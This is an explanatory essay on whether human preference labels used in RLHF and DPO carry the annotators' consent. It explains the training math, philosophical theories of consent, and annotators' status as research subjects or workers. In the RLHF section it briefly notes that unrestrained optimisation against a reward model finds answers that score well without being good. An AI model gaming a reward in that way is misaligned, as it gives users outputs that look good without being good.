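# Consent and Aggregation in Human Preference Data for AI Training

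## How preference labels are made and used, and what consent requires

A preference label records which of two language model answers to the same prompt a person picked. Developers collect many of these labels and use them to adjust a model that has already learned to produce text, so that it gives more answers of the kind people picked. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) credits this technique with the success of ChatGPT.

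The people who make the labels are called annotators, and they are usually paid. It is not obvious what they have agreed to. On one view, the labels are paid work, and no consent is needed beyond accepting the wage. On another, developers owe annotators an informed choice about what their judgements will train. Some doubt that any individual's agreement could matter much for a system with millions of users, and some think the real question is who has the authority to decide, for the public, how such a system behaves. The answer depends largely on what happens to a label after it is made.

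### From a choice to a row in a dataset

In one of Lambert's sample prompts, someone is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. A blunt reply tells the person to practise a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer one calls the panic a normal reaction and suggests a single practice run, then rest. Suppose an annotator sees both and picks the warmer one.

Prompts often come from customers. Most of the prompts for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for later work, came from people trying out earlier versions on a test page, where they repeatedly saw a notice that their data could be used to train further models. Annotators wrote the rest (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The replies usually come from the model in training or a closely related one. Lambert explains in the chapter *Preference Data*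 that models differ in how they write, so labels on a model's own outputs tend to train it better than labels on another model's.

Annotators often record more than a simple choice between A and B. Five-point scales are common, running from a strong preference for one reply, through a tie, to a strong preference for the other. Some early work used eight-point scales, which rule out ties. Some interfaces also let annotators write notes on the conversation. The InstructGPT annotators ranked several replies at once. Developers commonly break such rankings into pairs, so four ranked replies yield six comparisons.

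Developers often buy preference labels from a vendor, who recruits the annotators. The two agree on a long set of instructions that covers priorities and corner cases, and the vendor then delivers labels in weekly batches. Lambert describes an example contract that runs for six weeks and costs about half a million dollars. Developers discard much of the early batches as too poor to use, so an annotator's careful choices may never train a model. Ordinary users can also supply labels. ChatGPT has sometimes shown them two replies and asked which they prefer, and depending on the product, those clicks may train a later model or only help the company compare models.

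What reaches the training code is a row with three entries:

| Prompt | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A plea for help from someone panicking about tomorrow's presentation | The warm reply | The blunt reply |

A row of preference data usually doesn't record who made the choice or why. The reason might have been tone, accuracy, length or a guess at what the instructions required. Once ratings on a scale are reduced to a winner and a loser, strong and weak preferences look the same. A developer may keep some of this information as metadata, but the standard training formulas don't use it. The instructions are in a separate document that outsiders seldom see. According to Lambert, as of 2026 nobody has released an open model with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

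The label "chosen" means only that an annotator preferred that reply to the other one shown. Both replies may be wrong, or both may be good, and a model can learn from the pair either way.

### From rows to a reward

Training needs a score for each answer, and the rows contain only winners and losers. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a judge prefers one answer to the other:

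$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the judge prefers the first answer. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it.

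In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model, which is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. They adjust its parameters, written $\theta$, to make this loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

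Here $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and rejected answers, $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of rows, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, and $r_\theta$ is the reward model's score. If the reward model scores the warm reply two points higher than the other reply, the loss for that row is 0.13. If it scores the warm reply two points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training moves the scores towards the annotator's choice.

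The formula has no term for the annotator. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the mathematics, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that the method treats annotators as interchangeable, so one score merges many people's views.

The language model then trains against the reward model. The objective is:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{X}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

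$\mathcal{X}$ is a collection of prompts. $\pi$ is the language model in training, considered as a set of probabilities over possible answers, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before this stage. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two sets of probabilities have drifted apart and is zero when they match. $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for drifting: a large $\beta$ holds the model near its starting point, a small one leaves it freer to chase reward. Developers need the penalty because the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and unrestrained optimisation finds answers that score well without being good. (Halpern and colleagues write $\beta$ for the inverse of this weight, so in their formulas a larger $\beta$ means more drift.)

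No annotator has to take part in this last step. The InstructGPT annotators ranked answers to some 33,000 prompts. The model was then trained on 31,000 prompts without any human labels, while the reward model scored its answers. Halpern and colleagues describe how the learned preferences must generalize from the answers annotators compared to answers nobody compared, from the selected prompts to new ones, and from the annotators to a much wider population of users. They generalized well enough that annotators preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their annotators and researchers.

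### A reward without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains the language model on the rows themselves. It starts from a piece of algebra. For any given reward $r$, the RLHF objective has an exact best solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The best model $\pi^*$ takes the starting model's probabilities and tilts them towards answers with high reward. $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. Solving the same equation for the reward gives:

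$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is awkward, since computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains can serve as the score of an answer. Write it $s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the language model in training and $\theta$ now stands for its own parameters. Putting this score into the reward-model loss yields the DPO loss:

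$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_c) - s_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

An answer's score is how much more likely the model is to give it than the starting model was. DPO raises that score for chosen answers relative to rejected ones, as reward-model training does with a separate score. So DPO still has a reward, and the labels still shape it. Lambert thinks people often miss this, although the paper that introduced DPO is subtitled *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*.

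Because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, training often lowers the probability of both, with a larger drop for the rejected one. The trained model can therefore be less likely to produce the warm reply than it was before, even if the annotator picked that reply.

### Human labels in 2026

As of late 2026, human preference labels are one of several kinds of feedback used to train models. Where a task has a checkable answer, as in mathematics, developers can reward the model whenever it passes an automatic check, without anyone comparing answers. For open-ended tasks, another language model often judges the answers in place of a human annotator. This AI feedback became popular with Constitutional AI, a method from the developer Anthropic in which people write a list of principles and a model picks whichever of two answers fits a principle better. A newer variant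 uses rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a single prompt. For one prompt requesting five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibit, the criteria include giving exactly five and choosing each from a different culture. Lambert reports that most of the popular datasets for DPO and related methods now contain choices made by models.

Companies still use human labels. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI feedback is consistent but can be systematically biased, for instance towards long answers or the judging model's own style. NVIDIA has mixed human comparisons with model judgements in several of its recipes, and companies widely regard their human data as a competitive advantage. Nobody outside the companies knows the exact balance of human and AI labels in the latest models, or how much each contributes to a chatbot's manner.

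### What consent requires

Consent, in the relevant sense, is permission that makes an otherwise wrongful act, such as cutting someone's hair, permissible. Sun (2025), in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?*, calls consent morally valid when it creates such a permission. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, one person consents to another's doing something to them under a certain description. The consent covers the act only under that description, so a patient who agrees to an intimate touch as part of a cancer examination has not agreed to it for any other purpose.

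Under this definition, consent matters only where an act would be wrong without it, and part of the dispute is whether training on someone's labels is such an act. Consent is also between particular people. Healey (2018), in *Consent, Rights, and Reasons for Action*, argues that it matters mainly because of how it affects our moral relationships with one another. An annotator's consent could remove the annotator's own complaint without affecting a user's complaint.

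Consent is valid only if the person has the capacity to decide, enough information, and freedom to refuse. Whether someone has capacity depends on the decision. In *The Scope of Consent*, Manson describes someone with dementia who can decide whether a neighbour may come in, but perhaps not whether to have major surgery. The person must understand that the permission is theirs to give, and know something about the act and who will perform it.

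The information requirement is harder to specify, because nobody can know every fact about an act before permitting it. Different courts have required doctors to disclose what the profession normally discloses, what a reasonable patient would want to know, or what the particular patient would want to know. Philosophers also disagree about whether disclosure is enough. Participants in clinical trials often believe that the trial exists for their own benefit, even after a clear explanation. Some writers conclude that their consent is defective, while others think a researcher who explained honestly and gave them a fair chance to understand has done what valid consent requires.

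Consent must be free, so coercion invalidates it. Philosophers usually define coercion as a threat to make someone seriously worse off than they are or should be unless they agree. Bioethicists also worry about undue inducement, an offer so attractive that the person can no longer weigh the risks, though philosophers who have examined the idea think this is rarer than bioethicists assume. Whether a lack of decent alternatives invalidates consent is more contentious. Some say that a poor patient who has to join an unpleasant trial to get a life-saving drug does not consent voluntarily. But a rich patient whose only hope is a drug with nasty side effects has no decent alternative either, and nobody thinks a doctor must therefore withhold the drug.

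How strictly these conditions apply depends on the stakes. A surgeon must explain the operation properly and get the patient's signature, but a nurse drawing blood needs little more than for the patient to hold out an arm. Choosing the better of two replies is much more like the blood draw, at least if the annotator only has to consent to making the choice. If the annotator must also consent to the training of a system that millions will use, such minimal consent is harder to justify.

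That is a question about scope, which Dougherty (2021) defines in *The Scope of Consent* as the range of actions that a person permits by consenting. Someone who lends a camera to one friend does not permit another friend to take it, or the first friend to take the car. An annotator who accepts a job comparing replies consents to the task. Consent to use, meaning agreement that the labels may train a given kind of model, is a further permission that consent to the task may or may not include. Dougherty and Manson, whose essay has the same title, disagree about what determines scope. Manson looks to what the person intends to permit, against a background of existing rights, while Dougherty looks to evidence about how to interpret the consent.

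The closest medical parallel is the biobank, a store of human samples that researchers reuse for years in projects nobody had planned when the donors signed up. Manson argues that donors can consent to this, since all consent leaves many details open. Someone who lends a car, for example, does not approve each turn. But broad consent to future research does not cover selling the data or passing it to the police or insurers.

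Consent also differs from a promise in that a person can normally take it back. In *Fickle consent*, Dougherty (2013) defends the rule that a present refusal outweighs past agreement, because people need room to change their minds and the rule reduces mistakes about whether they consent. He exempts binding contracts, such as a lease that neither side can cancel, and refusals from someone who is not in a fit state of mind. He would count a patient who is overwhelmed by pain and begs the surgeon to stop as such a person. Sun disagrees about the patient, holding that consent to what others do to one's body must always be revocable, but accepts that consent over property need not be. For example, a person cannot take back a gift after giving it. Medical research gives participants a right to withdraw at any point.

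Neither philosopher's account gives annotators an automatic right to take back a preference label, because the label is not part of anyone's body and annotators usually make it under some kind of work agreement. Withdrawal is also limited in practice, since a developer can delete a label from the dataset on request, but this does not change a model already trained on it.

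## Why preferring one answer to another is not consenting to it

An annotator might agree to four different things: the task, the use of the labels in training, the model's eventual behaviour, and the imposition of that behaviour on everyone else who uses the model. Agreeing to the model's behaviour here means authorising the developer to make the model behave that way in the annotator's name.

A person can agree to some of these and not others. A translator might be happy to spend an afternoon comparing answers for pay but object to training a model that competes with translators. Someone else might welcome the training and like the way the finished model talks, yet think that no company should decide how a chatbot talks to millions of people.

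A label only ranks two replies to one prompt, so by itself it expresses none of the four kinds of consent. It doesn't establish consent to the task, because an annotator whom a manager had threatened or deceived into doing the job would produce the same data as a willing one. It doesn't establish consent to training either, because people who pick a reply on a website may not know that their clicks train anything. They also can't see the behaviour that will result, which doesn't exist yet when they click and will depend on thousands of other people's labels as well. Even if they did consent to that behaviour, they couldn't consent to it for others, because consent waives only the consenter's own claims. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) finds it implausible that a lone annotator has any authority just by being an annotator.

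### Two bad answers to a medical question

Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back. Reply A tells them to take two tablets every six hours, which risks a serious bleed. Reply B warns that the two drugs together can cause bleeding, but advises them to stop the warfarin until their back is better, which risks a clot or a stroke.

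A nurse is annotating two replies, A and B, on a form that only lets her choose one or the other. She picks B because it includes a warning that may at least prompt a patient to call a pharmacist, but she would not show either reply to a patient. The dataset still records B as chosen, and training raises B's score relative to A's.

The argument that her label is not consent runs as follows:

1. A preference label ranks one reply above another.
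2. Consent permits a particular party to do a particular thing.
3. Someone can rank one reply above another and permit nobody to do anything with either.
4. Someone can also permit what they rank lower.
5. So a ranking is not a permission, and nobody can infer the permission from the ranking without knowing more about the annotator or the setting.

The nurse illustrates the third step, and a little notation shows why the form matters so much. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, model a judge who sees two answers of perceived quality $q_A$ and $q_B$ and has a threshold, here written $t$, that an answer must reach to be acceptable:

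$$\text{reject both if } \max(q_A, q_B) < t, \qquad \text{otherwise prefer B if } q_B > q_A$$

A form with two buttons gives raters no way to reject both answers. If a nurse rates A at 1 and B at 2 on a ten-point scale, she picks B, even if she would accept nothing below 7. A colleague who rates two excellent replies at 8 and 9 produces the same kind of record. Because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the differences between scores, no amount of this data would reveal the lowest score anyone would accept.

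Some forms let people reject both answers. Chen and colleagues studied Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and can vote that both are bad. Visitors chose that option in 17% of about 1.8 million votes between May 2023 and August 2024. When the same two unchanged models were compared repeatedly during 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.9 percentage points a month, while the stronger model kept winning the same share of the votes that picked a winner. A developer who saw only the winners and losers would have missed this drop in acceptance. Nobody asked these visitors to permit anything, so the 17% doesn't measure refused consent.

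Other forms hide the rejection or discard it. The scale in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) allows a tie but offers no way to turn down both replies. The nurse could mark a tie, but so could someone who thought both replies were excellent. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) let annotators answer that neither response was valid in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, an NVIDIA dataset of over 40,000 comparisons. They removed a sample if even one of its three to five annotators gave that answer. This is a sensible way to clean data, but it means the nurse could keep her pair out of the training data without being able to use it to teach the model that both replies are dangerous.

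The fourth step, consenting to something one would rather not happen, is familiar from ordinary life. A host tells a guest that he may smoke on the balcony but hopes he won't. Alexander (1996) observes in *The Moral Magic of Consent (II)* that people are often relieved when a permission they have given goes unused. An annotator might likewise prefer short replies and label accordingly, yet not object if the developer trains the model to give long ones.

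*Some Common Confusions About Consent in Rape Cases*, by the legal scholar Peter Westen, distinguishes factual consent from legal consent. A person factually consents to something by wanting it unconditionally, by preferring it under the circumstances, or by being indifferent enough to leave it to others. Under this definition, the nurse, who has only two bad replies to choose from, perhaps factually consents to B, which might seem to justify calling the preference consent.

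Westen applies the definition to a woman in Texas who submitted to rape at knifepoint so that her attacker would not stab her. He holds that she factually consented but did not legally consent, so the man had no defence. Hurd (2005), in *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?*, a review of Westen's book, denies that she consented even factually. Hurd would reserve the word "consent" for acquiescence that changes what another person may do, and the woman's submission gave her attacker no rights. The two disagree about how to use the word, but neither thinks that a preference among bad options creates a permission when the person isn't free to refuse them all. The definition also fits the nurse badly, because preferring one text to another is different from preferring that a company train a model on it.

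### What a click could mean

Whether a click could ever amount to consent depends on what consent is. In *The Moral Magic of Consent*, Hurd (1996) argues that consent is a state of mind in which one person intends another's act. Morally, the consenter need not do anything observable, though duress, youth or insanity can invalidate the consent. Alexander agrees that consent is mental but denies that anyone can intend another person's act. He argues that the consenter intends only to give up a moral objection to that act.

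If either Hurd or Alexander is right, a click is at most evidence of what an annotator has in mind. Hurd's view requires annotators to intend the training, while Alexander's requires only that they have dropped any objection to it. Many probably have, but they would have done so when they took the job or read a notice about data. Judging B better than A is a separate thought, and an annotator who objects to the training can make the same click.

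Critics of the mental view find the idea of secret consent strange. The Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) gives the example of someone who claims to have consented to an operation without telling anyone. Manson, in *Permissive consent*, describes a woman whose boss asks to ride her vintage motorcycle. She would refuse if she thought it worked, but she believes it is broken, so she says yes to please the boss. It starts, and the boss rides off. On the mental view, the boss has wronged her because she never gave up her objection. Manson finds this hard to believe, since the woman freely and knowingly led the boss to think she was giving permission. Defenders of the view can reply that the boss did wrong but was not to blame.

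Manson's other case is harder for defenders of the mental view. A woman privately welcomes a suitor's kiss on the hand, but says no because a richer suitor is watching. If the first suitor kisses her hand anyway, the mental view implies that he does her no wrong, but Manson thinks he plainly does. Manson concludes that nobody can consent in thought alone.

In *The Scope of Consent*, Dougherty also holds that consent is behaviour, specifically behaviour that expresses the consenter's will about what another person does. Woodard explains in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent* that, on this account, an act falls within the consent if the evidence supports reading the consenter as intending to permit it. It must be evidence that both sides should reasonably accept, and it includes whatever the recipient has a duty to find out, for instance by asking. Higher stakes can call for stronger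 evidence.

This view more readily allows a click to count as consent, because the click's meaning depends on its setting. Picking B on a screen that shows only two replies expresses an opinion about them. If the screen also says that the developer will train its models on the choice, the same click could express permission for that training, even if the annotator has private reservations. Woodard objects that this test is hard to apply because people often disagree about what evidence counts. That is less of a problem here, because the developer designs the screen and can add a question about consent. The annotator then gives or refuses consent by answering it, and the ranking still expresses only an opinion about the replies.

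The two views can diverge over a small gesture, as in the American case *O'Brien v. Cunard Steamship Co.* (1891). As Hurd tells it, a woman joined a line of newly arrived immigrants getting smallpox vaccinations and held out her arm, without realising that she was about to get an injection. Hurd thinks that the doctor violated her rights but has an excuse, because he could not reasonably have known. Someone who locates consent in behaviour could say instead that she consented. But holding out an arm in a vaccination line is an obvious way to give permission, whereas picking the better of two replies obviously means something else.

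Westen notes that Canada's rape law defined consent as a choice the person subjectively makes, while Minnesota's defined it as words or overt actions. European data protection law, the GDPR, also requires an outward expression of consent. According to *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025), it must be a clear affirmative act that is free, specific, informed and unambiguous, and it must cover each purpose separately. The GDPR allows companies to process personal data on grounds other than consent, but a developer who did rely on consent could hardly treat the choice of reply B as unambiguous agreement to training.

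### Consent under a description

O'Neill (2001) explains in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* that consent to an action under one description does not automatically carry over to what that description logically implies, to the action's consequences, or to more specific versions of it. An annotator who clearly agrees to compare replies to help improve an assistant does not thereby consent to the resulting reward, to the model trained on it, or to what that model tells a patient.

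In a later article, *Some limits of informed consent*, O'Neill illustrates this with events at Alder Hey, a hospital in Liverpool. Some parents had agreed to the removal of tissue from their children's bodies, and objected when they learned that the hospital had removed organs. She holds that the parents were right, as a point of logic, that they had not agreed to this, even though organs consist of tissue.

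Similarly, the nurse may have agreed to "help make the assistant safer", and preferring B to A may be one way of doing that. But that doesn't mean she agreed to make an assistant more likely to tell people to stop taking their warfarin, even if her label has that effect. If she had seen a warning on the screen that the model would learn to answer more like the reply she picked, she might have refused to pick either.

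O'Neill recommends giving people a limited amount of accurate information, with easy ways to get more and to change their minds. Her argument does not require developers to list every possible consequence, since a long enough form overwhelms the person signing it. In *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics* (2007), she and Manson argue that more specific consent is not always ethically better. She has also said that, with proper safeguards, general consent should cover the reuse of anonymous medical data. Her argument could therefore allow broad consent to training, but annotators would still have to give it.

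Dougherty would allow consent to cover slightly more than the consenter had in mind. In an example of Woodard's, someone tells a friend to bring their dog to a summer house, imagining a golden retriever, but the friend has a Labrador. The invitation plainly covers the Labrador too. Similarly, an annotator who knowingly agrees to train "a chatbot" probably permits training a somewhat larger one than they imagined. It is hard to say how far any individual's consent extends to uses that nobody foresaw, however carefully the developer words the agreement.

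### Tacit consent

Perhaps taking part is enough to count as consent. The classic version of this idea is Locke's argument, in the *Second Treatise of Government*, that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to obey its laws, whether by owning land, taking lodgings for a week or just travelling on the highway. By analogy, an annotator who logs in, reads the instructions and starts work has tacitly accepted the terms.

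Tacit consent plausibly covers the labelling task itself, and a signed work contract would make that consent explicit. But Locke's argument establishes a duty to obey, whereas the developer needs permission to use the labels afterwards. For Locke, the obligation also lasts only while a person enjoys the benefit that created it, and living quietly under a country's laws doesn't make someone a member of its society, because membership requires an express promise. By the same reasoning, an annotator has to follow the labelling rules while labelling but does not become a party to whatever the developer later builds.

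Hume replies in *Of the Original Contract* that people can consent tacitly only if they think the matter depends on their choice. A poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages is not free to leave the country. Hume compares inferring the peasant's consent from his staying to inferring that a man consents to a captain's authority because he remains on the ship, when someone carried him aboard asleep and he would drown if he left. Hume allows one fairly good case of tacit consent, a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its government and laws.

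Some annotators are like that foreigner. They know before they start that their labels will train chatbots, and they have other ways to earn a living, so it is reasonable to say that they tacitly consent to this use. Others don't know what the labels are for or can't afford to stop, and Hume's reply applies to them. O'Neill warns more generally that tacit consent is too easy to find. People can fail to object without agreeing, because they haven't noticed what is going on or because they fear the consequences of objecting.

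Even when taking part counts as tacit consent, that consent does not depend on which reply the annotator prefers. If the nurse consented to the use of her judgement by knowingly taking part, she would have consented just as much by picking reply A. So her consent cannot be consent to reply B, or to a model that gives replies like it.

### Hypothetical consent

A developer might instead appeal to what annotators would have agreed to if asked. Doctors reason this way when they treat an unconscious patient who would surely want the treatment. Most annotators would probably let a developer train on ordinary comparisons, such as the one about the nervous presenter. If so, a developer who forgot to ask hasn't gone against their wishes and has probably done them little harm, which counts in favour of the use being reasonable.

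Presuming that annotators would agree is still not the same as having their permission. Manson points out that the power to consent is discretionary, so people may refuse on a whim or against their own interests. A neighbour who would certainly have lent a ladder can still complain if someone takes it without asking. When the law attributes consent to people who never gave it, Westen calls this "imputed consent" and classes it as a legal fiction. His example is the rule, in force in some jurisdictions when he wrote, that a woman who marries consents to all later sex with her husband. The fiction protected the husband exactly when his wife refused. The stakes are far lower with preference labels, but presuming that annotators would agree likewise makes a difference only for those who would not. Doctors also presume consent, but they do so because an unconscious patient can't answer, whereas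 annotators are already answering questions and could be asked.

Whether people would consent also depends on what the developer asks. The nurse might well agree if a developer asked to use her comparisons to improve a medical assistant, but she would refuse if it asked whether the assistant could tell patients to stop taking their warfarin, even though her label marks that reply as chosen.

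## The view that labels are paid work and need no further consent

On the view that labels are paid work, an annotator sells a judgement about two replies much as a translator sells a translation. Once the translator has delivered the work and been paid, the client can publish it without asking again, even if the translator thought the book foolish. The translator also has no say over who reads it. On this view, if the annotator freely accepted fair terms, the developer owes her the agreed pay and decent conditions, and may train on the label without asking her again.

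Someone who holds this view can accept that an annotator doesn't give permission to train on her preference just by stating it. They can argue that the contract gives that permission, or that none is needed because consent matters only where an act would otherwise wrong someone. Training does nothing to the annotator's body, and the data usually doesn't identify her. She may dislike the finished model, but a typesetter may also dislike a newspaper's politics, and nobody thinks the newspaper needs the typesetter's consent to its editorials.

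Many researchers already treat labelling as ordinary paid work. *Beyond Fair Pay* (Shmueli, Fell and colleagues, 2021) quotes course slides from Carnegie Mellon University that told students paid labelling needs no ethics approval because it isn't an experiment on people. For *PRISM* (2026), a study of language models' internal activity, members of a related lab labelled model outputs as part of their regular jobs, without a separate ethics review. *ReasoningShield* (2025) reports that it involved no research on human subjects because its experts took part only as professional annotators. According to *Human participants in AI research* (2023), the Association for Computational Linguistics' checklist for authors also distinguishes annotators from research participants, though the paper itself favours giving both the same protections.

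### Information about a person and information from one

*Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2023) gives the fullest defence of treating annotators as workers. Crowdworkers are people who do short paid tasks through sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk). The paper examines whether they count as human subjects under the Common Rule, the US regulations for research that federal agencies conduct, support or regulate. If they do, a research ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB), must look at the project before it starts.

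The definition is in HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), from the US Department of Health and Human Services. Research is a systematic investigation meant to produce generalizable knowledge. A human subject is a living individual "about whom" a researcher does at least one of the following:

- obtains information or biological specimens by intervening on the person or interacting with them, and then uses, studies or analyses what they obtained;
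- obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates private information or specimens that can identify the person.

An intervention might be drawing blood or changing someone's surroundings. An interaction can be as slight as an exchange of messages. Kaushik and colleagues illustrate the combinations with examples from machine learning:

| | Researchers study the information | Researchers use the information |
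|---|---|---|
| **Intervention** | A randomised trial of ways to organise crowdwork | Training a model on data from a game built for the purpose |
| **Interaction** | Analysing a survey run on MTurk | Training a model on labels from crowdworkers |

Researchers who collect labels for training interact with the workers and use what they provide, but the definition also requires the information to be about the worker. In a trial of a blood pressure drug, each reading is about a patient, even though the researchers want to learn about everyone with the disease. A worker who marks the nouns and verbs in a sentence provides information about the sentence, not about themselves.

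Crowdworkers are sometimes clearly human subjects. In one experiment, researchers paid one group of workers to write questions about a passage, and another group to write questions that a model would answer wrongly, with a bonus for each success. They compared the two sets of questions to see how each set-up had influenced the workers' behaviour. In another experiment, each worker wrote seven truths and seven plausible lies, and the researchers analysed how lying varied with age and gender.

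Universities interpret "about whom" differently. Whittier College's board advised that interviews about things, products or policies, such as asking students about cafeteria menus, may fall outside the definition. Loyola University's board included any study that surveys or interviews people and publishes the results, whatever the questions are about. An advisory committee to HHS addressed the phrase in its 2022 guidance on AI research, but it was asked about data assumed to be private and identifiable, and it answered only that the people in such data are human subjects. The guidance doesn't settle whether an annotator is a human subject when no name is attached to the labels.

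### The argument from symmetry

Kaushik and colleagues argue that the classification of a task should depend on what the task is, not on who does it. Researchers often label small datasets themselves. One team hired crowdworkers to highlight the passages that supported a document's label, while another team did its own highlighting. More recently, two licensed therapists who coauthored *TherapyGym* (2026), a study of therapy chatbots, did the annotation for it. If the task is the same, the researchers and crowdworkers are either all human subjects or all part of the research team.

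There are three reasons to count all labellers as part of the research team. First, researchers who label their own data are not experimenting on themselves. Second, the labels help build the tools of the research and are not the evidence it analyses. Third, if providing information for a study made someone its subject, everyone who works in a laboratory would be a subject, since colleagues give each other information all the time. Kaushik and colleagues call that consequence absurd.

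One possible counterexample is that employees and contractors can do identical work but have different legal protections, so who does a task sometimes matters. Kaushik and colleagues reply that earlier agreements can change what people are entitled to without changing whether the activity is work or research.

The symmetry argument is persuasive about tagging nouns and verbs, but it doesn't fully support the paid-work view. It shows what kind of activity labelling is, and someone can do a task without agreeing to every use of the result. Researchers who label their own data have chosen the project and know its purpose. The lab members who labelled for *PRISM* also knew what their labels were for, but a hired annotator may know neither the purpose nor the client. Shmueli and colleagues note that the Common Rule typically doesn't cover research in industry, so it has little direct force over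 chatbot companies. For most commercial preference labels, the distinction between "about" and "from" therefore matters as a moral argument.

### Two loopholes

The distinction also lets researchers sometimes avoid ethics review by dividing up a project without changing what they do to the workers, a problem that Kaushik and colleagues discuss at length.

Kaushik and colleagues first describe a scenario in which one team collects data and another analyses it. Several teams have hired crowdworkers to write questions or sentences, trained models on the results, and released the data with an anonymous code for each worker. These teams may not have needed review, because they analysed only what the workers wrote. Other researchers later used the codes to study the workers, testing whether models trained on some people's writing also worked on other people's, and training models to guess who had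 written what. They may not have needed review either, because they never dealt with the workers and the data were anonymous. A single team that did both would have needed review. Kaushik and colleagues propose closing this gap by adding "releases" to "uses, studies, or analyzes" in the definition of a human subject.

In the second scenario, a single team does all the work and files two protocols. Under the first, it collects information from and about the workers but analyses only the information that isn't about them. It then anonymises the data and analyses the information about the workers under the second. None of the data is public, so the added word wouldn't help. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that boards review related studies together as a portfolio. This is difficult in machine learning because researchers often think of their questions after they have the data.

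The same could happen with preference data. Suppose a company releases medical comparisons with a code for each annotator, and someone later uses the codes to identify annotators who favour deferential answers or distrust drugs. A nurse who was paid to compare two replies is now the subject of a study she has never heard of. Whether a label is about her therefore depends partly on what other people later do with it. She wouldn't learn this from a contract that only permits the buyer to use the labels.

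The rule may soon change, though perhaps not in the direction Kaushik and colleagues want. Gill (2026), in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, reports that HHS has given notice of a forthcoming rule as part of a deregulation drive. Gill, who criticizes the plan, writes that it would redefine undue influence on vulnerable subjects.

### Protection as workers

Kaushik and colleagues recommend that the law and ethics of employment should protect annotators who aren't human subjects. They point out that employers often hold sensitive information about their staff, such as Social Security numbers and background checks, and that work, like research, can threaten people's welfare and autonomy.

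The value of that recommendation depends on what protections annotators actually have. Many are independent contractors, who aren't covered by US minimum wage and overtime law. *Responsible Research with Crowds* (Silberman, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2018) describes how clients on MTurk could refuse to pay for completed work for any reason. This option was meant to stop cheating, such as answering a survey at random. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists low wages, unpaid training time and unclear evaluation standards among the problems US data workers face.

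Monitoring is also disputed. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints under European data protection law about Outlier, a platform where Scale AI hires freelancers to train models. The complaints concern how much information Scale AI collects about these workers and whether it has lawful grounds to collect it. Scale AI replied that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. As of early November, regulators had not found any wrongdoing (Popular AI, 2026, *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*).

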